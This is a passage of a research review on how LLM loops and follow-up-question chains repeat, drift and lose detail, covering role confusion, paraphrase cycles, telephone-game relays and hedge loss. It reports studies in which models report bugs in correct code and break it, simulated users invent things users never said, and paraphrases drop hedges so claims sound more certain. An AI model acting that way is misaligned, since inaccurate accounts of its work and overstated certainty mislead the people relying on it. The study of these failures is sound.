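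The usual failure differed by model family. Among the Qwen turns in the breakdown, 78.5% restated the original prompt. The gpt-oss models repeated or continued the assistant's answer in 70.2% of turns, and GLM-4.7 wrote planning notes in 43.0%. These last two failures are forms of role confusion, in which the model keeps writing as the assistant in the user's turn. If a chain used such text as its next prompt, that prompt would often contain no request.

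A user would be unlikely to send some of the turns that passed the test. In one, which began "We need to decide if", gpt-oss-120b tried to work out for itself whether a certain compound is chiral. The judge accepted this because it continued an unresolved part of the answer. The rates also depend on the judge. On Coval, a set of real conversations, the same model's follow-up rate was 43.0% with an earlier, smaller judge and 16.1% with GPT-5.4 mini.

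### What changes the result

A solved exam question leaves little to ask, so these benchmarks may understate how often models would write follow-ups in a chain. Shekkizhar and colleagues also tested models on real conversations with the final user turn removed. Qwen3.5-2B, which produced follow-ups at most 2% of the time on IFBench and GPQA Diamond, did so in 36.7% of health conversations. The benchmark rates may be low because many training conversations stop after one answer, which would teach a model that a user marker usually precedes a fresh request.

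Cutting off the last quarter of each answer (or the last 25 tokens, if that was more) tested whether the measure responded to the answer. The follow-up rate on GSM8K rose from 1.0% to 55.0% for GLM-4.7 and from 0.0% to 24.2% for gpt-oss-120b, but stayed at zero for Qwen3.5-27B. This shows that the first two models' user turns depend on the answer. It doesn't show that cutting answers short would improve a chain, since one of the new follow-ups was "Complete your answer."

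The gain for gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond is also uncertain. Its rate was 18.7% with cut answers, while its rate with full answers was 1.0% in the control experiment and 20.7% in the main results.

The other control added a general question, such as "What do you think?", to the end of the answer. On IFBench, this raised gpt-oss-120b's follow-up rate from 1.3% to 25.7%. GLM-4.7 wrote different text 99% of the time, but its follow-up rate rose only from 4.7% to 5.0%. Qwen3.5-27B changed only 6.3% of its turns, and its follow-up rate fell from 1.0% to zero. Ending each answer with a question therefore doesn't reliably produce a good next prompt.

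Training had a larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 multi-turn examples built from 200 hard maths problems, using an approach meant to make assistants better collaborators. Supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce example answers, raised follow-ups on IFBench from 1.0% to 48.0%, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that led to better conversations, raised follow-ups to only 10.0%, but accuracy rose to 67.4%. Neither method trained the model to write user turns, so practice answering in longer conversations was enough to change what it wrote as the user.

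### Asking for a follow-up question

Models stay relevant much more often when they receive an explicit instruction. In *Bridging Information Gaps with Comprehensive Answers*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 questions from an internet forum, each with a human answer. The model wrote a fuller answer, listed what the human answer had left out, and asked about those gaps. People who checked 100 of the resulting questions rated 94% as valid and 91% as related to the original question and answer. The models and starting questions differed from those in the user-turn study, so the higher figures can't be attributed to the instruction alone.

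If each step of a chain had an independent 9% chance of producing an unrelated question, only 39% of ten-step chains would have none. Real steps aren't independent, but a rate that looks good for one question can still allow a lot of drift over a whole chain.

A related question may still ask for nothing new, and the reviewers did not rate those 100 questions for novelty. Liu and colleagues did test the novelty of questions from a much smaller model, BART-large. They counted a question as informative only if its answer appeared in the fuller answer but not in the original human answer. By this test, 25% of the model's questions were informative after training on human follow-ups, and 36% after training on GPT-4's follow-ups.

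One of their examples contains both repetition and drift. Someone had asked for an explanation of a heuristic, and the person who replied doubted that they could explain it to a five-year-old. The model trained on human follow-ups asked "What is a heuristic?", a near-duplicate of the original question. It also asked how to tell whether you can explain something to a five-year-old, which drifts from heuristics to the replier's aside.

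The same weakness appeared earlier in *FOLLOWUPQG* (Meng, Cao and colleagues, 2023), where about 30% of questions from small models sought no new information. The human follow-ups in the paper averaged 43.6 words, because people often summarized what they had understood or added a condition that limited the question. An instruction to reply with only a short question would discourage these details.

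High similarity to the seed question doesn't prove quality either. In *From Superficial to Deep* (2025), smaller models scored higher for topic consistency partly because they paraphrased the text they were given. A program that rewarded closeness to the seed could select near-duplicates.

Even a new and relevant question may not help much. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) compared follow-up questions adapted to each person's answers with four fixed ones. A model then used the interviews to predict other things about the 26 participants. Its accuracy was 0.402 with the adapted questions and 0.394 with the fixed ones, a difference well within the margin of error. For a chain with a familiar kind of seed question, a short fixed list might be a sensible baseline.

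The latest answer is often enough context for writing one plausible question. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025), 104 of 146 follow-up questions from interviews needed at most one earlier speaker turn as context. *OnePred* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict what real users would ask next. The model averaged 45 out of 100 with the whole conversation and 43 with only the latest exchange, on a scale where 50 means the right topic but a different question. The study excluded conversations whose next question seemed unpredictable and counted the best of several guesses. A wrong prediction can still be a good question, so these scores don't measure drift. They also don't show that a chain can do without its history.

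People's follow-up messages to chatbots give a rough standard for comparison. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 2,155 conversations between people and chatbots. After the first request in each conversation, about 76% of user messages extended or deepened the earlier task, 17% made a completely new request, and only 7% retried or varied an earlier one. A chain in which a third of the prompts reword old ones would be far more repetitive than these users' messages.

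### Speaking for the user

Role confusion can return even when a model is told to act as the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested this with conversations in which the user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant says it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. A model playing the user should not supply the answer, but GPT-4o did so about 61% of the time and the smaller GPT-4o mini about 20%.

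In another of their tests, which is closer to topic drift, the assistant failed to answer a question and suggested a different subject. GPT-4o, as the user, kept to the original question 71% of the time, while a small model trained on real users' messages did so 95% of the time. Going along with suggestions is useful in an assistant, but in a chain it lets a stray remark in one answer determine the next prompt. These are old models, and the tests deliberately encouraged them to leave the role or the subject.

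Newer models still repeat themselves in some situations. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, had current models write the next user message in real conversations where the assistant had disputed something the user believed. In 21.2% of cases, one of them, GPT-6 Luna, replied that the assistant had misread the request, compared with 5.7% for real users. Claude read 40 of these messages and found that 19 insisted on the request in other words and another 19 reinterpreted it, often by inventing something the user had never mentioned. When the assistant had agreed with the user, the rates were 3.5% for GPT-6 Luna and 2.8% for real users. This kind of repetition is therefore most likely in a chain whose seed question contains a mistake that the answer corrects.

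None of Huang's simulated users changed the topic, but 6–10% of real users did. Huang thinks the prompt probably caused this. If so, an instruction can keep a model on topic for one turn without preventing it from restating the request.

Some evidence of this role conflict comes from a model's internal activity. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, had Qwen3.5-9B reflect on the same conversations from the user's side and the assistant's side. They subtracted its average internal activity for the assistant's side from that for the user's side to get a direction associated with the user role. This direction pointed modestly away from most assistant traits, such as being accommodating and cooperative. Its strength declined during simulated conversations, so a model may become less user-like as a run continues.

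Pushing the model along this direction made its messages shorter, more casual and less packed with information. When asking for help with flat-pack furniture, the adjusted model left out the instruction manual, the parts and the tools that the unadjusted model had mentioned. Making a prompt sound more like a user's can therefore make it less specific. Other common differences between simulated and real users matter less here. For example, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found questions in 18.8% of simulated user turns and 9.8% of human ones, but extra questions are hardly a problem when the program is meant to produce questions.

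Simulated users can also do well on the qualities a chain needs. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge model's scores for clarity and awareness of context differed by only 0.01 to 0.03 between simulated and human users. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* that assistants instructed to act as users usually covered the task well but sounded unnatural. Simulators trained on real users' messages sounded more natural, but they sometimes copied earlier turns word for word or switched to the assistant's role partway through a message.

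Gul and colleagues gave every simulator a written description of what the user wanted. BabyAGI's objective serves a similar purpose. A plain question chain has only its seed question, and once that is answered, the model has no indication of what the person wanted to learn next.

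## How the standing instruction makes a chain settle or wander

The standing instruction is the same at every step, so the effect of a slight tendency in its wording can build up over a long run. An instruction to rewrite a text more clearly keeps the model close to the existing text, while an instruction to make it more surprising moves the model away from it. Researchers have tested both kinds of instruction in loops that rewrite, criticise or extend a text. None of these loops generates follow-up questions, so applying the results to a question chain takes some inference.

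### Settling, cycling and wandering

Tacheny divides loops into three regimes. A contractive loop settles in one region of meaning, an oscillatory loop cycles among a few regions, and an exploratory loop wanders without settling in any. In a question chain, settling would produce a run of near-duplicates, cycling would produce near-duplicates with other questions in between, and wandering would produce topic drift.

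Tacheny's program tells the regimes apart by looking for clusters, which are stretches of consecutive steps with similar meaning. It goes through the run in order and adds each text to the current cluster if the text's calibrated similarity to the previous one is at least 0.8 and the cluster's dispersion stays below a limit (0.1, 0.2 or 0.3) with the text included. With the patience setting at 2, the program leaves out up to two failing texts in a row as outliers and closes the cluster at the third.

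### One sentence, rewritten and negated

Tacheny tested two instructions on deepseek-r1:8b, a model with 8 billion parameters, at temperature 0.8. Both runs began with "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations," lasted 50 steps, and passed only the latest text to the next step.

The first instruction was to make the sentence slightly more fluent while preserving its meaning exactly. Each text's similarity to the previous one stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the starting sentence levelled off near 0.75. With a dispersion limit of 0.2, the program found two clusters, one from the start to step 18 and the other from step 21 to the end. With a limit of 0.3, it found a single cluster and left out 13 of the 51 texts as outliers.

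Even so, the meaning changed more than the instruction allowed. "Generations" became "different eras" at the first step, and by the last step music was fostering connections "across cultures and time zones". The final sentence also adds references to centuries of history and a shared emotional experience. Each rewrite was close to the one before, but the small changes added up until the run levelled off. *Drift No More?* (2025) found similar levelling off in rewriting tasks and in conversations between a simulated user and an agent, so it probably isn't limited to Tacheny's sentence.

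The second instruction told the model to summarize the text in one sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Similarity to the previous text mostly varied between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the start was mostly below 0.2. The program found no clusters at any setting. Tacheny therefore classifies this run as wandering.

The full text of the run, which Tacheny prints, suggests a more regular pattern, in which the chain drifted away from its seed and then cycled between two opposite claims. The model left music within three steps and moved on to the nature of reality. From step 21 to step 50, every odd-numbered text describes reality as fixed or ordered, and every even-numbered text describes it as fluid, subjective or chaotic. Some texts nearly duplicate much earlier ones. For example, step 35 differs by only a few words from step 14, which reads "Reality is a unified,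 objective truth that exists independently of human perception".

The cluster test can't detect such a cycle because it requires neighbouring texts to have a similarity of at least 0.8. Here neighbouring texts contradict each other and score well below that, so no cluster can form. Tacheny defines cycling as movement among clusters, so even a regular loop counts as wandering if it changes sides at every step. Comparing each text with all earlier ones, as in the third reading above, would probably reveal the repetition.

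Two runs from one sentence can't establish how instructions work in general. Tacheny concludes that the instruction, not the model, controls the regime, but an experiment with a single model can't separate their effects. Chance also affects where a loop ends. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran pairs of 30-step loops on GPT-4o-mini with the same starting prompt and settings, and about 35% of the pairs ended in different clusters. The rate may differ for Tacheny's loops, which kept no history while Kaplanski's kept up to 12,000 characters, but a single run is still weak evidence about where a loop will end.

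The contrast between the two instructions is harder to attribute to chance, because it appeared at nearly all 50 steps. It is still unclear whether other models and sentences would produce the same contrast, or how loops behave under less extreme instructions.

### Why paraphrases go back and forth

Larger experiments confirm that a loop can return to earlier text every second step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, with each paraphrase becoming the next input. They measured how closely each text matched the one two rounds earlier:

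τ = 1 − (1 / (M − 2)) × Σ d(T(i), T(i−2)), summed from i = 3 to M

Here M is the number of rounds, T(i) is the text after round i, and d is the edit distance between two texts, scaled so that 0 means identical and 1 means entirely different. τ is 1 when every text is identical to the text from two rounds earlier. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

A high score could also mean that the text had stopped changing, so Wang and colleagues compared every round with every other. The even-numbered paraphrases resembled one another, and so did the odd-numbered ones. In one example, the paraphrases in rounds 7 and 9 described the US Senate filibuster as a "safeguard" that stopped 51 senators from "dominating" the minority. The round 8 paraphrase used "protection" and "overpowering" instead.

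The cycle arises because if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is also a good paraphrase of B. A model that sees only B must find different words for the same meaning, and the wording of A is often the most likely choice. Since the loop keeps no history, the prompt doesn't show that the model has already used that wording.

Wang and colleagues found similar cycles when GPT-4o-mini repeatedly polished a paragraph (0.86) or simplified it (0.83). Scores were also high when it translated between English and Chinese (0.87) or switched between formal and informal style (0.65). The last two results are weaker evidence because the instructions alternate, so the text must return to the same language or style every second step. Negation is reversible too, which would explain the alternation in Tacheny's second run.

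The cycles were hard to break:

- **Different wording or models.** The cycle persisted when the program chose at random among four paraphrasing prompts, and when it alternated among four models.
- **Higher temperature.** The cycle was still visible at 1.5. Beyond that, the output became nonsense.
- **A request for variety.** A longer instruction demanding varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. Texts two rounds apart then differed by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.
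- **Edits between rounds.** Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.
- **One more step of history.** When the model also saw the previous paraphrase and had to avoid both wordings, it fell into a three-step cycle.

Given the last result, showing a model its most recent question may not prevent repeats, because the model may avoid that question and return to the one before it.

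The method probably made these cycles stronger than they would be in an ordinary chain. In each round, the program generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one. When it picked a candidate at random instead, the cycles weakened, with little loss of meaning.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, show how much the way a model picks tokens affects whether a chain settles. They ran rephrasing loops that started from 450 opening sentences of books, film scripts and news articles. When the models always took the most likely token, the loops soon settled on one sentence or a short cycle of sentences. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

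At temperature 0.7, exact repetition was less common. GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences in the first 50 steps, depending on the type of text. In 66% to 76% of runs, it was still producing new sentences between steps 451 and 500. But Geng and colleagues count a sentence as new if a single word differs, so a loop can keep producing new sentences without any new meaning. In a question chain, those sentences would be near-duplicates.

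For GPT-4o-mini, switching between picking the most likely token and sampling randomly also changed the number of different sentences more than switching between two rephrasing prompts did. This is compatible with Tacheny's finding, because both prompts asked for the same kind of change. Rewording an instruction may matter little if the new wording still tells the model to keep the meaning.

### Instructions to improve or correct

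Telling a model to improve a text seems to leave more room for progress than telling it to paraphrase the text. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models revised their own answers to arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks in 144 sequences of ten steps. In half the sequences, they received no outside information.

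In that half, the average edit distance between consecutive versions fell from 0.193 at the first two steps to 0.087 at the sixth and seventh. Claude 3 Haiku's fell furthest, from 0.143 to 0.023, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 0.265 to 0.167. As the wording settled, accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly, and wrong answers persisted.

The other half received one outside check at the third step, such as a calculation or a verified fact. The amount of change then rose by 28%, from 0.148 at the second step to 0.190 at the fourth. DeVilling reports no gain in accuracy from the check, so the result shows that new information can make a stalled text start changing again, but not that it corrects errors.

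The instruction probably caused part of the decline. It ruled out adding new information except at the check, so following it left less and less to change. Even with this decline, only 9 of the 24 GPT-4o-mini sequences without a check stalled, which DeVilling defined as the average change over three steps falling below 0.05.

An instruction to find faults can keep a loop making changes without improving anything. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had models repeatedly find and fix bugs in C++ programs written for 20 competition problems, with no record of earlier changes. In runs that started from correct programs at temperature 0, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke a working program 29% of the time and repaired a broken one 6% of the time when it could fix only the most important bug at each step. When it could rewrite the whole file, the rates were 17%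 and 4%.

Many of these runs ended in cycles that added and removed the same changes indefinitely. Cycles were more common and longer when the model fixed one bug at a time, perhaps because each small edit created an inconsistency that the next edit undid. The model could have replied that there were no bugs, but it often reported one in a correct program.

### Vague and specific instructions

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, compared vague and specific instructions over 12 turns. They used 50 tasks each from scientific idea generation, coding and mathematics, with four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b. After the first turn, each prompt contained only the model's previous output and an instruction, not the original task. The vague instructions were variants of "improve it", and the specific ones named a goal, such as making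 an idea more practical or code faster.

In chains of ideas, an instruction to be "more novel and surprising" moved three of the four models far from their first idea. The table below gives the distance between the first and last ideas (1 − cosine) and the share of two- and three-word phrases in the last idea that had not appeared before.

| Model | Distance from first idea | New phrases at turn 12 |
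|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.734 | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.702 | 61.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.657 | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.384 | below 8.4% |

Llama-3.1-8B's last idea was more than 16 times as long as its first but consisted almost entirely of phrases the model had already used. The same instruction produced drift in most models and repetition in this one, which suggests that the instruction alone does not decide the outcome. By contrast, an instruction to "refine" the idea consistently kept models close to their starting idea.

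With code, repeated revision did more harm than good. In the runs where Claude Sonnet 4 was later told to make its code faster, its first answers passed the tests 90% of the time, but pass rates for the stronger models often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. Under vague instructions, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. The loop's design probably contributed to the falling pass rates, because a model that no longer has the problem in its prompt may easily remove something the problem required.

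Asking for each step to be explained in more detail seemed to help with mathematics. Javaji and colleagues report that by the last turn, Llama-3.1-8B had 82% of answers correct under this instruction, compared with 34% under "improve it" and at most 22% when it had to try a different method. These figures call for caution because the problems were hard competition questions marked by a judge model, and the small Llama model finished ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 76%. Only about 1% of the phrases in Llama's last solutions were new, so it is difficult to see how the model could have found correct methods late in the chain.

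Specific instructions can still cause drift. "Make this idea more novel and surprising" is more specific than "improve it", yet it caused some of the largest movements in the study. The kind of change requested seems to matter more than how specific the instruction is.

### What this implies for "ask one follow-up question"

These experiments suggest that instructions to preserve meaning produce near-duplicates, while instructions that reward novelty produce drift. If each step can undo the one before, as with negation, the chain can return to the same few texts even though consecutive texts differ greatly.

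"Ask one follow-up question" falls between these types and most likely produces gradual drift. A follow-up must connect with the latest answer, which limits how far a question can move in one step, but it must also ask for something the answer didn't cover. These small movements can keep adding up because the questions don't have to preserve a fixed meaning. A paraphrase does, which probably helps its distance from the start level off.

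Two-step cycles should be less common than in paraphrasing, because the natural follow-up to a question is rarely the question before it. They can still occur when two subjects lead to each other. In the pickling chain, an answer about salt might mention that acid also holds back bacteria, which prompts a question about acid. The answer to that might mention salt, and if the chain keeps no history, the next question could be about salt again.

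The instruction also requires a question at every step, even when the subject is exhausted. The bug-fixing loops suggest that a model with nothing useful left to ask may reword an old question. Letting the model reply that no question remains might help, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an equivalent option and often failed to use it.

Small changes to the instruction's wording could make a chain repeat itself more or drift faster. "Ask a clearer version of this question" is close to paraphrasing and should produce near-duplicates. "Ask the most surprising question this answer raises" should produce faster drift. Replacing "this topic" in Haldar's instruction with "fermenting whole cucumbers at home" would keep the subject fixed, although the model could still produce near-duplicate questions about cucumbers. These predictions come from other kinds of loop, and testing them would require several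 runs of each wording from many seed questions.

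## How detail is lost from one prompt to the next

Loss of specificity works much like repeated copying with errors. Each new prompt carries over some details from the text before it and leaves others out. If a detail has probability p of surviving each step, its chance of surviving n steps is

S(n) = p^n

| Steps | p = 0.95 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% |
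| 20 | 36% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.003% |

A practical question usually needs several details, so it tends to fail before a given detail is lost. The pickling question from the invented chain specifies whole cucumbers, their weight, the amount of water and the temperature. At p = 0.95, the chance that all four details remain after ten steps is 0.95^40, or about 13%.

This arithmetic assumes that losses are independent, that every detail is equally likely to survive, and that no lost detail returns. Losses aren't independent if dropping one phrase, such as "in 2 litres of water at 18 °C", removes two details together. The average number of surviving details is then the same, but some runs lose almost everything while others lose little.

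Some details are more likely than others to survive from one prompt to the next, so applying the first step's loss rate to every later step underestimates how many remain. Suppose half the details survive each step with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.7. About 85% remain after one step, and a constant loss at that rate would leave 3% after 20 steps. The actual share would be 41%, nearly all from the more durable half. Details can also return, because the program reinserts the seed question or the model happens to generate them again. If a detail survives each step with probability p and a missing one returns with probability r, the share present levels off at r / (r + 1 − p). With p = 0.95 and r = 0.05, that is one half.

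### Passing a message along

In the telephone game, people whisper a message down a line and compare the last version with the first. Several research groups have run the same experiment with language models, which pass on, translate or rewrite a text at each step. None of these experiments had the models ask follow-up questions.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, come closest to testing the arithmetic. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 details in it. They then ran 100 chains in which Gemini 3.0 Flash passed the story along 100 steps. At each step, the model saw only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent.

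About two-thirds of the details disappeared in the first 20 steps, which matches a p of about 0.95. After 100 steps, the average chain still had 8.8 details, whereas that rate would have left about 0.1. The loss had almost stopped, as you would expect if some details were much more durable than others.

| Kind of detail | Share left after 100 steps | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Places, organisations, sums of money, quantities | 50% or more | over 100 steps |
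| Vote counts, dates, names of people | 25–50% | 7–57 steps |
| Percentages, claims, hedges, quotations, durations | under 25% | 1–3 steps |

A half-life of one step means p = 0.5, while a half-life of 100 steps means p = 0.993. The ranking comes from a single story, though, and some categories contained only one detail. For example, the only sum of money was the $4.7 million cost of the renovation, which is the story's main news. A less important sum might have been lost as quickly as the percentages were.

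The messages also shrank to about 50 words, which leaves little room for 26 details. Much of this loss came from the model following the instruction to keep only the important parts. When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model at the end of the chain to present the message to a human reader, none of the lost details returned, so asking for a fuller prompt late in a chain may not restore them.

Embeddings would have been little help in detecting the lost detail. The final messages still had a similarity of about 0.78 to the original story because they were about the same libraries.

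Another of their experiments shows that a detail's survival can depend on what else is in the text. An environmental argument for building apartments kept 34% of its content when it was passed on alone, but 14% when it was combined with three other arguments. An argument for free speech on campus kept 18% alone and 27% when combined with others. A prompt that combines several conditions may therefore lose the less prominent ones faster than if each were passed on alone.

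### When the instruction is to keep everything

Models lose details even when told to preserve all the meaning. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave small models this instruction and had them translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 documents of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and news). A judge model compared the facts in each version with those in the original.

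Translation through French, German or Dutch preserved facts much better than translation through Thai. Chains that used four intermediate languages and two models lost facts fastest. Their factual score fell to 0.054 by the tenth round and 0.04 by the hundredth, on a scale where 1 means full agreement with the original. When the models rephrased 30 news articles in English instead, the loss was steadier and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

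One article began with a lorry driver fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. By round 50, the fine had become compensation and an explosion had been added. By round 100, the recipient was a small car. The number 50,000 stayed in the text but no longer described the car's value, so a program that only checked for the original numbers would have missed the error.

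At a temperature near zero, Llama-3.1-8B lost a few facts in the first two rounds of translation through French and then remained stable, while at temperature 1.0 it kept losing them. Prompts that told the model not to add, omit or change any details also reduced the loss. The rates probably overstate what a current model would lose, because the models tested had seven to nine billion parameters and translation creates errors that a chain in one language avoids.

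### Hedges and conditions

Words such as "may" and "possibly" are easy to drop, but they change what a sentence claims. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from research findings and radiology reports. A judge model then rated whether each new sentence expressed more or less certainty than the original. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

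Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive ones. For the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. These rates are imprecise because people agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain, though the judge matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did.

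Low temperature had the opposite effect here to its effect in the translation experiments. Always choosing the most likely token increased the changes in certainty, mainly by making sentences more confident. A setting that preserves facts may therefore still remove hedges.

Models can also make text less confident. When Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, the hedged versions became more assertive and the most assertive ones became less so. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the extremes fell from 4.81 to 0.60. Belem and colleagues chose half of their radiology sentences because they contained a hedge or similar marker, so a move towards the middle would often have raised certainty there too.

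In a question chain, dropping a hedge can create a false premise. If an answer suggests that grape leaves may keep pickles crisp, the next prompt might ask why they keep pickles crisp. Counting names and numbers would not reveal this loss, because only the word "may" has disappeared.

### What takes the place of lost detail

Older mathematical models of people learning from one another may explain what replaces the lost detail. As *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarises them, when each learner sees only the previous learner's output, the chain drifts towards what the learners already expected. A language model's text would likewise become more typical of its training and less tied to the seed question.

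Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for such end points, which they call attractors. They ran six models for 50 steps from 20 human-written texts, with five runs for each combination. The instruction was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, then fitted a straight line for each property:

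final value = I + s × starting value

If s is between 0 and 1, the attractor is at I / (1 − s) and its strength is 1 − s. For example, if texts of 1,000 characters end at 600 and texts of 2,000 end at 800, then s is 0.2 and I is 400. The attractor is at 500 characters and has a strength of 0.8, so the starting length has little influence on the final one.

The "continue" instruction produced the strongest attractors and "rephrase" the weakest. Asking a follow-up question constrains the model less than rephrasing does, so the model's own tendencies may dominate sooner. But none of the four properties measures specificity. Length is the closest, but texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B.

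### Loops of pictures and captions

Loops that alternate between pictures and captions show this replacement most clearly. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected Stable Diffusion XL, which draws a picture from a prompt, to LLaVA, which describes the picture, and used each description as the next prompt. They ran 700 chains of 100 rounds at seven temperature settings. All of the chains ended in generic images, which fell into 12 main motifs such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors.

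The result also held for other pairs of models and for longer, more elaborate starting prompts, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*. Some runs of up to 1,000 rounds settled on one generic motif after about 100 rounds, then switched suddenly to another hundreds of rounds later. Hintze suspects that the motifs reflect what people most often photograph, and therefore what the models saw in training.

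Some subjects seem to disappear faster than others. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) ran similar loops starting from photographs. In loops that began with a toilet or a fire hydrant, fewer than 40% of the images still showed one from about the tenth round. The other categories, including people, elephants and trains, did not show the same drop.

These captions serve as prompts, but every detail has to pass through a picture. A picture can't show that a brine is at 18 °C or that somebody wants to avoid vinegar, and the captioner can only describe what the picture shows. A text chain can copy both details word for word. The picture loops therefore support the idea that a model fills gaps with typical content, but their speed and 12 motifs shouldn't be assumed to apply to question chains.

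### Rare words disappear while vocabulary grows

Kong and colleagues tracked words through 200 rounds of conversation among three models that had no task. From the first 40 rounds, they selected the most common words and the rarest words, with each group making up 10% of all word use. In the last ten rounds, 92.2% of the common words were still in use, but only 17.4% of the rare ones were. The range of meanings also narrowed in this setting.

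Total vocabulary still kept growing, but that total includes every word used so far, so it can never fall. If each block drops five old words and introduces five new ones, the total rises by five while the number of different words in each block stays the same.

Chance alone would produce part of this pattern. A word that makes up one in 10,000 words of a conversation has a 33% chance of appearing in a block of 4,000 words, even if the models keep using it at the same rate, while a word that makes up one in 100 is almost certain to appear. The survival analysis has no baseline for this effect, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the models using rare words less over time.

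Kong and colleagues calculated a baseline for vocabulary growth by drawing words at random with the same overall frequencies. By round 500 of their longer runs, the models had used 3,572 different words, compared with 3,382 expected from random drawing, so chance would produce most of the growth up to then. In rounds 801 to 1,000, however, the models introduced new words at about twice the expected rate.

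Chance has a more lasting effect when a model is retrained on its own output. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) retrained simple word-prediction models this way for 12 generations, starting from *On the Origin of Species* and *Moby-Dick*. The loss of rare words almost exactly matched what random sampling alone would predict. A word that occurs once in a text has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of the same length, and a model trained only on that sample can't produce it. In a self-prompting chain, the model doesn't change, so a lost word can return at any step.

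Rare words are also an imperfect stand-in for details. "Whole" and "2 litres" are common expressions, but a pickling question may depend on them.

### Invented detail, and the gap in the evidence

Some loops add detail, such as those that use the instruction described earlier to explain each step more fully. A chain of follow-up questions can also pick up new names and numbers from every answer. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that some Qwen models copy the previous question word for word, which loses no detail but produces near-duplicates.

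Added details may be false. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) tested four Qwen models in simulated conversations and scored whether the text so far avoided unsupported real-world details. Scores fell by 7 to 8 percentage points between the first turn and the second. This shows that a prompt can become more specific and less reliable at the same time, which a measure based on names and numbers would record as an improvement. The drop doesn't show that the models invented more each turn, because each score covered the whole conversation up to that point and an early invention also lowered later scores.

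No study appears to have directly measured how specificity changes along a chain of follow-up questions. The relay experiments suggest that if each step received only the previous step's text, the chain would lose many of the seed's details within the first few steps but keep the seed's main subject much longer. But a follow-up question isn't meant to be a copy, so an experiment would have to distinguish the loss of details the chain no longer needs from the loss of conditions that still apply.

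## What happens over long runs with no task

Most of the loops described so far had something to work on, such as a question, a news story or a text to rewrite. Researchers have also run loops without a task, where the results depend more on what the models tend to write on their own. These runs have no seed question to drift from, but they can still repeat themselves or cover a shrinking range of subjects. They also suggest what a question chain might turn to once it has exhausted its original subject.

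### A thousand rounds of conversation

In the longest of these experiments, Kong and colleagues had three copies of the same model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds. The prompt gave each copy a name and told it, "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules." It set no topic, goal or role. The copies spoke in random order, in messages of up to 200 tokens, and reacted to one another's messages. Each copy saw the most recent messages and some older ones retrieved from its stored history. GPT-4-mini directed messages to their recipients but added nothing to the conversation, so this was a closed loop. They ran the experiment three times with each of five models: Phi-4, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-4-mini itself.

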